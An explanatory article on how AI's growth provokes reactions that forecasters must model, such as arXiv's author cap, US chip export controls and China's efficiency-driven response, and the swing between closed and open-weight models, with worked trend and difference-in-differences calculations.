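# Self-Generated Opposition in AI Trends and How Forecasts Should Model It

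## What self-generated opposition is and how trend forecasts work

Self-generated opposition is resistance that a development provokes by its own growth. As artificial intelligence (AI) has spread, governments have restricted sales of advanced chips, publishers have blocked the programs that collect their text, some firms have given away models much like those their rivals sell, and towns have rejected data centers. Each was a response to something AI developers had done, and each could change what they did next. Forecasters often predict the course of AI by trend extrapolation, assuming that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. That rate reflects opposition that has already taken effect but not opposition still to come, and how much this omission matters varies from case to case.

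### A cap on scientific papers

A small case from 2026 has most of the parts of self-generated opposition. arXiv is the world's largest preprint server, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the last two. At the older rate, September 2026 would have brought roughly 24,700 papers.

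AI tools account for much of the difference. They speed up research, but they also make it easy to produce what arXiv called "thin papers of narrow scope" and to split a single study into several papers. In response, on October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at any time (Gault, 2026). October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

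The cap is a reaction, meaning a change in behavior by people, firms or governments that an AI development provoked. A chip factory that cannot expand fast enough may also slow AI, but that shortage is a bottleneck rather than a reaction, because nobody at the factory is responding to AI.

A damping reaction slows the trend that provoked it, which is what arXiv hoped for. A diverting reaction leaves the overall pace much the same but changes who leads, by what method or at what price. In a small example, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months starting in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that the pause was meant to ease the load on moderators and to encourage authors of such papers to distribute them some other way. Papers posted elsewhere still exist, so the pause could reduce SocArXiv's intake without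 changing the total output of AI papers. Whether it counts as damping or diverting therefore depends on which of the two is counted.

Reaction delay is the time between the development and the point at which the reaction measurably affects it. If the reaction is a rule, the delay lasts until the rule has a measurable effect, not just until it is announced.

Four questions apply to any case of this kind:

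1. What triggered the reaction?
2. How long did it take?
3. Which way did it move the trend, and how far?
4. Would the change have come anyway?

The trigger for arXiv was the moderators' workload more than the number of papers. Boboris reported that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors was submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks. AI had made papers easy to write without making them equally easy to check, and the extra work fell on the people who decided what arXiv accepted.

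The delay is harder to state, because the cap was not arXiv's first move. Gault describes three earlier steps. A little less than a year before the cap, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science; Avasthi (2026), a scientist critical of the policy, describes the rule as a demand that such papers pass peer review first. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI-generated junk. If we count from September 2024, which is arXiv's own point of comparison and not necessarily the month the surge began, the first rule took a little over a year and the cap took two. The reaction delay is longer than either, since submissions were still rising in October 2026.

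The cap did not visibly slow growth in October. At 40% a year, or about 2.8% a month, September's 40,363 would have grown to about 41,500, and the actual count was about 1.5% above that. A single month is weak evidence, though, because months differ in length and in how many conference deadlines fall near them, and many October papers were presumably under way before anyone had heard of the cap.

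There are also reasons to expect a weak effect. The cap does not affect people who submit one or two papers a month, so the total can keep rising if more people submit. It also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted the day after the announcement that large collaborations would get around the cap by having different co-authors submit.

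The last question calls for a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the event being judged, and two counterfactuals are involved here. The first is whether arXiv would have imposed a universal cap if AI had not changed how papers are written. It probably would not have. Moderators could already limit unusually prolific submitters, and Boboris explains that this had sufficed because there was a practical ceiling on how fast people could produce independent work. The second is whether October's total would have been different without the cap, which is much less clear. The figure of 41,500 is an estimate of that counterfactual, and it assumes steady growth. Growth had been speeding up, so an uncapped October might have gone well past 42,152, in which case the cap reduced submissions even though the total still rose.

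Even a clear fall in submissions would not show that the poor ones had gone, because a researcher who produces sound work quickly with AI tools meets the same limit as a spammer. Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours volunteers can spare, and points out that rejected submissions count toward an author's limit of two. Boboris, speaking for arXiv, calls the cap a stopgap that gives it time to improve moderation, so a forecast should not project this reaction forward as if it were permanent.

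### The straight line in the logarithm

The estimate for October was a trend extrapolation in miniature. The method suits quantities that grow in proportion to their present size, as chip production does when this year's sales pay for next year's larger order. Growth of that kind is exponential. On an ordinary chart it curves upward ever more steeply, but the logarithm of the quantity rises in a straight line:

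ln x(t) = ln x(0) + g t

Here x(0) is the quantity today, x(t) is the quantity after t years, ln is the natural logarithm and g is the growth rate. If the quantity multiplies by m each year, then g = ln m. A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of past values, takes its slope as g and extends the line.

For example, in *AI in 2030*, the research organization Epoch AI expected the stock of installed AI chips, the specialized processors on which developers train and run models, to keep growing 2.3-fold a year. The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of 2.3, or 0.833. Over four years, the logarithm of the stock rises by 4 × 0.833 = 3.33, so computing capacity would grow by a factor of e^3.33, or about 28. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or 0.83 years, about ten months.

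The answer is very sensitive to g, and g depends on which years and chips go into the fit. The 2.3 figure matches Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips alone since 2019. A later Epoch AI fit, based on the quantities sold each quarter by all the major chip designers since 2022, gave 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in quarterly additions is roughly comparable to growth in the installed stock, because when additions grow at a steady rate, the total soon grows at nearly the same rate.

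| Data behind the growth rate | Growth per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in place, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 28-fold |
| All major designers, quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| All major designers, quarterly sales since 2022 | 3.3-fold (2.7 to 4.1) | 119-fold (53 to 283) |
| All major designers, quarterly sales in 2023 only | about 6-fold | about 1,300-fold |

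At the end of 2023, a forecaster who extended that year's growth rate for two more years would have predicted a 36-fold rise in quarterly additions. At the rate Epoch AI later measured, they rose about sixfold. The gap can be explained without opposition, because the 2023 figure came from a surge of orders after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, when Nvidia's new H100 chip was reaching buyers. The surge was itself a response to AI, but it sped the trend up. Departures from a trend line are therefore poor evidence of opposition until someone has investigated their cause.

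Trend forecasts can also be too low. Epoch AI estimated that the global stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in its *AI chips* put a year's growth at 2.6-fold. Both are faster than the 2.3-fold trend. Similarly, a trend line through arXiv's 2016 and 2024 numbers projected 24,700 papers, but there were more than 40,000.

Few careful users of trend extrapolation treat the line as the whole forecast. Epoch AI, for example, found that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and recommended taking that rate as a baseline before considering bottlenecks or speed-ups. Opposition needs a separate adjustment only if it is new or growing, because the fitted trend already includes the effect of constant opposition. The trend in chip sales since 2022, for instance, includes whatever effect American export controls had in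 those years. Because reactions are delayed, a line can keep fitting well for a year or two after the people who will eventually slow the trend have begun to organize.

### Trends that provoke reactions, and forecasts that do

The reactions so far have responded to events, as when arXiv changed its rules after papers piled up. This pattern, in which a trend provokes a reaction that alters the trend, can be called the trend loop. It occurs whether or not anyone has published a prediction.

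In the forecast loop, people react to the prediction itself. Suppose that arXiv's staff had extended the trend line, forecast about 79,000 monthly submissions for September 2028, and imposed a cap to prevent that. If the cap worked, the forecast would have helped make itself wrong. A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely. The loop can also run in the opposite direction. Investors often pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives, based on what they believe AI will later be able to do, so a forecast of rapid growth that persuades them helps bring about that growth.

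One can tell the loops apart by asking whether the reaction would have happened if the forecast had never been published. arXiv's moderators were already overwhelmed in September 2026, so the cap belongs to the trend loop. Government decisions are often harder to classify because officials act both on what AI can do now and on what they expect it to do later.

In the trend loop, a forecaster can estimate the reaction, adjust the forecast and stop there, but in the forecast loop people may respond to the adjusted forecast as they did to the original, which changes the outcome again. Researchers study this problem under the name performative prediction and look for a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people have acted on it.

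Reactions also provoke further reactions. If co-authors do take turns submitting, arXiv might respond by limiting authors instead of submitters. Something similar has happened on a far larger scale with chips. The United States responded to progress in AI by restricting exports of the most advanced processors to China, and Chinese laboratories responded by working on methods that get more out of the processors they have. A forecaster who considered only the export controls would expect damping, while one who also considered the Chinese response might find that much of the effect was diversion. An estimate made before the second reaction takes hold will credit the first with an effect that may not last.

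## Chip export controls and the Chinese response

Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, so the US government could limit China's access to them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China. It has revised the restrictions several times since, often because buyers or sellers had found a way around the previous version.

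### What each rule closed off

The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded both of two speed limits, one for calculating and one for exchanging data with neighboring chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated just as fast but were legal because they had slower links. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering link speed, which ended sales of both variants, and extended the license requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's peak calculating speed.

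By late 2024 the U.S. government was also targeting China's own chipmakers. In December it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need, and of more chipmaking equipment. It added about 140 companies to the Entity List, which names organizations that American suppliers need a license to ship to.

Policy then went back and forth. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set up tiered licensing worldwide, but BIS announced in May, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule. The government had required licenses for the H20 in April but relented over the summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China.

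| Date | Change | What it closed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips with both fast calculation and fast links | A100, H100 | A800, H800, rental abroad |
| October 2023 | No more exemption for slow links | A800, H800 | H20, rental abroad |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Key supplies for Chinese chipmakers | H20, rental abroad |
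| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | H20, for a few months | Rental abroad |
| December 2025 | Permission for some H200 sales | Nothing (a loosening) | H20, H200, rental abroad |
| November 2026 | License requirement for data centers serving Chinese firms at scale | Large-scale rental abroad | Small-scale rental, Chinese chips |

Chinese laboratories could rent restricted chips for so long because of legal advice that predates modern AI. BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around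 the shipment limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's parent company is American.

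The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s at one data center or a linked group of data centers would therefore reach the threshold. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s. That cluster would have about 2.7 times the threshold performance.

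Large-scale rental ended just over four years after the first controls, and a scandal helped trigger the rule that ended it. The administration issued the rule after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship that raised national security concerns, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). But some policymakers had long called rental a loophole, and lawyers at Wiley described the rule as long-awaited, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content.

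### How slow links led to cheap training

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a version that reasons at length before answering. Both performed close to leading American models, and the company reported a training run that cost remarkably little. The V3 technical report is detailed enough to trace how hardware restrictions can change a model's design.

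The H800 moves data to neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips that pass intermediate results back and forth. Slow links leave these expensive processors idle. A laboratory with H800s therefore has a strong incentive to do less calculation for each piece of text and to move less data while doing it.

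DeepSeek reduced the computation needed per token (a word or piece of a word) with a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. In most layers of V3, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one more that handles every token. V3 therefore uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on each token.

The experts that a token needs may be on different chips, so this saving requires more communication between chips, which is where the H800 is weak. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication, and scheduled it to overlap with calculation so that neither had to wait for the other.

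A third method reduces memory use. When a model writes, it keeps a record of each earlier token so that it can refer back to it in a step called attention. In a conventional design of V3's size, with 128 attention units each storing two lists of 128 numbers, the record takes 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers, less than 2% as many, and reconstructs what it needs. DeepSeek introduced this technique in its V2 model in May 2024. It saves little during training but makes the model much cheaper to run for users.

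The fourth is low-precision training. Developers commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit numbers take half the space, so the chips store and send half as much data, and the H800 processes them about twice as fast. Rounding errors could ruin a long training run, so the engineers kept the master copy of the parameters and several sensitive steps at higher precision.

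DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct results until the model learned to work through long chains of reasoning. In a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, the company reported that this extra stage cost about $294,000 on 512 H800s.

The famous $5.6 million figure is for V3. It comes from multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers the final training run, including a short stage of fine-tuning. It excludes earlier research and test runs, as DeepSeek stated in the report, as well as salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At around $30,000 each, a typical price for an H100 at the time, 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. The $5.6 million is a fair measure of the final run's efficiency, but it understates the cost of building a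 laboratory that can do such a run.

Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, followed a similar path with a weaker chip, the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the code that Tencent published with its Hunyuan-Large model in November 2024. Tencent trained the model using a mixture of experts, 16-bit numbers and software that splits a model's working data across many machines. The H20's larger memory, 96 gigabytes against 80 for the usual H100, also helped because fewer chips can hold the same model.

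Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect, but their own evidence complicates this. Tencent had publicly reported using A100s and H100s for other models, and Chinese firms also stockpiled chips before each ban, bought them on the black market and rented them. Some of the software came from American companies that faced no chip restrictions. Google introduced the 16-bit format that Tencent used, and Microsoft built the splitting software.

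### Huawei and the domestic route

China's other response to scarcity is to make its own chips, and the telecommunications company Huawei is central to that effort. The United States put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in 2019, and Huawei later lost access to the most advanced foreign chip factories. It now designs AI processors called Ascend, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces without the most advanced equipment because export controls keep that equipment out of China.

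Huawei's Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so the company compensates by connecting more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that it calculates faster than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time but uses about four times as much power. That is a reasonable trade for China, which has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips.

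Huawei's research spending kept rising after the listing, but more slowly than before, although it is often cited as proof that sanctions spur innovation. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports spending of 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 19% a year over the first three years and about 12% a year over the next four, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too high. Research rose sharply as a share of revenue, largely because revenue fell.

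Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, announced its Zhenwu V900 in September 2026, and its chief executive called it China's most powerful AI chip. Alibaba also plans to train its next model on Chinese-made chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, says in the same article that domestic chips can support some inference (running finished models for users) but that training the most advanced models still takes the best processors. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some training and some inference.

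It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the controls. China launched Made in China 2025, a program aimed at leadership in high-tech industries, seven years before the first AI chip rule. The controls brought Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise have passed over their chips, but also cut those designers off from memory and tools they needed. Both effects are still under way, and the net result will depend on how good the next generations of domestic chips are.

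### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

Economists have studied older export controls with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how two groups changed over the same period, one subject to a policy and the other not:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose firms subject to an export control raised research spending from 100 to 180, while similar firms not subject to it went from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the control is 80 − 30 = 50. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a growing economy. This works only if spending in both groups would have risen by the same amount without the control, so the estimate depends on finding a good comparison group.

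Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found an unusually good comparison group. In June 2007, BIS restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Its draft listed 77 product categories, but it dropped 18 after public comments. They compared firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the 18. Because officials had considered controlling all 77, the two groups should resemble each other more than importers in general would.

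The controls cut the value of restricted goods that treated firms imported from the United States by 89.5%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. Yet the firms' research spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. They patented more both within and outside the restricted fields. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

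These results are only suggestive. Officials did not choose the 18 categories at random. They weighed military usefulness, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same goods, so they probably tended to restrict the goods that were hardest to replace. When Liu and colleagues matched firms one to one on size, growth and past research, patenting still rose significantly but research spending did not. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patents in related fields rose by 361%, but that was an increase of only 0.07 patents per firm per year, from a base of about 0.02.

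*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, compared Chinese firms on the US Entity List with unlisted firms that had similar patent records. After listing, firms' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality using citations from other patents. The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while other listed firms patented more.

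The most severe estimates concern the firms' finances. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed companies and found that revenue fell by 58% on average relative to comparable firms, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. The firms' solvency did not change significantly, which suggests that they shrank without failing. However, only 149 of 1,227 listed Chinese entities had enough data, and a firm had to keep reporting for three years after its listing to qualify, so failures would not appear. The fifth-year figure is based on firms listed before 2020. The economists also could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new, unlisted affiliate, which would make the damage look worse than it was.

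Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. The 2007 rule took an input away from a broad group of importers, who kept their customers and foreign partners. Listing singles out a company by name, and its customers, lenders and research partners may all back away. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a firm can lose half its revenue and still file more patents.

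Hayakawa and Yang found that listing did not significantly change firms' research spending but did reduce their assets. They suggest that this drop in assets may explain why several earlier studies reported a rise in research as a share of assets. If a firm spends 10 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 80, the ratio rises from 10% to 12.5% without any additional research.

None of these estimates transfers easily to AI. The outcomes are patents and revenue rather than model capability, and the effects build over years, while a leading laboratory may release a new model every six months. Compute is also an unusual input because AI researchers need it for the research itself as well as for the final product. A firm that lost access to an imported machine part in 2007 could have its engineers develop a substitute without needing the part.

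The chip controls also leave no obvious comparison group. They apply to all Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese response to them affects American laboratories, which read DeepSeek's papers and can use its methods.

### Did the controls cause the efficiency?

Without a clean experiment, one can ask whether Chinese laboratories became more efficient than the existing trend predicted. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This trend is a reasonable baseline because nearly all of that period came before the controls.

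Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, about a sixth as many. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^(21/8), or 6.2, in the 21 months between the two releases. So the baseline trend alone would have let a laboratory match GPT-4 in December 2024 with about as much compute as DeepSeek used. But DeepSeek surpassed GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The original GPT-4 scored 125.8, and an updated V3 from March 2025 scored 136.5. DeepSeek therefore seems to have been ahead of the central trend, though not necessarily outside the plausible range, a factor of about 3 to 18 over those 21 months.

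American companies were making rapid gains too. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, scored 127.0, slightly above the original GPT-4. OpenAI charged $0.15 per million input tokens for it, compared with $30 for GPT-4 at launch. A 200-fold price cut in 16 months is hard to explain without large gains in efficiency, even if OpenAI also accepted thinner margins to win customers. More efficient models let a company serve more users with the chips it has, so even a firm that can buy any chip has a reason to improve efficiency.

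A few more of Epoch AI's estimates allow a closer comparison:

| Model | Laboratory | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

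There is evidence for both views. xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 to produce a model with about the same score, as one would expect if plentiful chips make a company careless. But OpenAI, which faced no imposed chip shortage, got the same result with gpt-oss-120b using only slightly more compute than R1. It did so seven months later, after DeepSeek had published its methods, so it may have borrowed some of them. Chinese laboratories may also have saved compute by training on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, in which case part of their apparent efficiency comes from copying.

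Some of DeepSeek's methods fit its hardware closely, which supports the view that the controls drove its efficiency gains. Setting aside 15% of a chip's processing units to manage communication between chips would be strange unless the links were a problem, and the H800's links were slow only because of the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is good evidence that the controls shaped particular engineering choices. There is less evidence that DeepSeek would have built a much less efficient model without the controls, because mixtures of experts and low-precision arithmetic were already established, and the compressed attention memory would have saved money on any chip.

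The shortage DeepSeek faced was also milder than many accounts suggest. It could buy H800s legally until October 2023, and High-Flyer had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the first ban. V3 is therefore evidence of what a well-equipped laboratory can do with slightly weakened chips, but it provides little evidence of what a laboratory would do if it could get hardly any.

Defenders of the controls also argue that scarcity hurts research more than it hurts any single training run. Better algorithms come from trying many ideas and testing the promising ones at a realistic scale, and a laboratory with a tenth of the chips can test far fewer. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of these experiments. And when a Chinese laboratory finds a better method and publishes it, American laboratories can apply it to a much larger stock of chips, so both sides gain and the hardware gap remains.

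I find the evidence most consistent with a modest effect, in which the controls pushed Chinese engineers to adopt efficient methods sooner and more thoroughly, though the whole field was already moving toward those methods.

### The lag, and the squeeze of late 2026

Chinese models have not caught up with American ones, as they would have if efficiency had fully made up for the missing chips. Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Controls tightened during that period but China kept competing, which fits a diverting reaction better than a strongly damping one. The lag does not show what the controls achieved, however, because nobody knows whether China would have caught up without them.

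A rough calculation shows how a shortage of chips might translate into months. Suppose that progress depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that both countries have the same methods and grow at the same rate. Then:

lag in years = ln(US compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, for a combined annual factor of about 12.7. According to a tracker cited by EconoTimes, about 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China. At the combined growth rate, this sevenfold gap implies a lag of about nine months. China's share excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Counting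 them at that level would raise China's share from 10% to 15% and reduce the lag to about seven months.

The agreement with Epoch AI's average is partly luck, because national totals are a crude proxy for what any one laboratory uses. The difference of about two months is more useful. By this estimate, permanently losing the rented chips would set China back much less than the November headlines implied. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. The gap would be larger if the restrictions also slowed the annual growth of Chinese compute, since the ratio inside the logarithm would then keep rising.

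Other routes narrowed at about the same time as rental. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had permission to sell some. Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each supplied about a third of the compute inside China by the tracker's estimate, with the smuggled share the least certain. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then declined. The apparent decline may only mean that smugglers became better at hiding shipments, but prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which points to a real shortage. American AI companies were also moving against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from the US government and their American rivals at once.

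On November 18, soon after the new rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba, which had just reported a 53% rise in quarterly revenue from AI cloud and compute services, expected cloud growth to slow over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028.

The smaller laboratories look more vulnerable. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. According to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from the usual six months. The next version, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release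 GLM-5.5 in November, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Interested parties made these forecasts and explanations within days of the rule, and some of the delay has other causes. Z.AI had already missed its November date and hoped to finish by the end of the year, less than two months after the rule took effect. Existing data centers still have until February to seek licenses. Executives who must tell investors about a late model also have a reason to cite the rule. Still, the reports come from several companies with different businesses, and the firms most dependent on overseas chips expect the longest delays, which is what we would see if the rule were slowing them down.

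If the delays appear in released models, the November rule will count as a damping reaction for Chinese AI. The earlier controls look mostly diverting. The rule may not slow the world's frontier, since American companies set that pace. China's next stage depends on how fast domestic chips can meet the demand. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. The analysts AFP interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) likewise saw a short-term loss of access and a stronger incentive for Beijing to develop its own chips. Sun, the Counterpoint analyst, thinks the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips, and that China might retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals whose processing it dominates.

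## Closed models and the release of open-weight rivals

Chinese laboratories under the chip controls trained models cheaply and also gave them away. DeepSeek published the weights (the trained parameters) of V3 and R1, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. Laboratories were releasing weights before the controls, and much of the practice began in the United States, so American export policy alone does not explain the free releases.

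### How the leaders closed and others opened

OpenAI published its early models. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, citing possible misuse, but released it that November. It never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 model. Researchers could read a detailed paper about GPT-3 but could use the model only through OpenAI's paid service. In March 2023, with GPT-4, OpenAI also stopped describing its methods. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety.

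*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, explains that when progress depends on huge training runs, a laboratory's commercial advantage lies in its training know-how, infrastructure and choice of data. Firms protect these as trade secrets, and keeping model weights private helps them do so.

EleutherAI, an online group of volunteer researchers, formed in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, and by early 2022 it had released a model about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Meta followed in May 2022 with OPT, a model the size of GPT-3 that researchers could request. In February 2023 Meta offered Llama on similar terms, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online. Meta then released Llama 2 as a free download for businesses as well as researchers.

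| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Private |
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama | Researchers only, then leaked |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Private |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Public |
| August 2023 | Alibaba | Qwen-7B | Public |
| September 2023 | Mistral (France) | Mistral 7B | Public |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | Public |
| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Public |
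| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Public |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Private |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Public |

OpenAI's return to open weights is the best-documented reaction in the table. On January 31, 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. In March he announced plans for an open model, and on August 5 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The concession was limited, because two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model that scored roughly ten points higher than gpt-oss on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

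### Why a laboratory gives a model away

A laboratory with the best model can charge for it, while one with the fifth-best model has few paying customers to lose by giving it away and may win users, recruits and investors. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, as saying in March 2024 that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were the ones who might do it. Moonshot had not yet opened its main models. By August 2025 it had openly released Kimi K2, and Yang described the choice as part conviction and part market tactics. He said openness would not improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a startup that wants to build a specialized legal assistant on K2.

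Followers also gain from one another's releases. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, compares the Chinese labs to a study group in which each member builds on what the others publish. For example, DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so it did not have to pay to train those base models itself.

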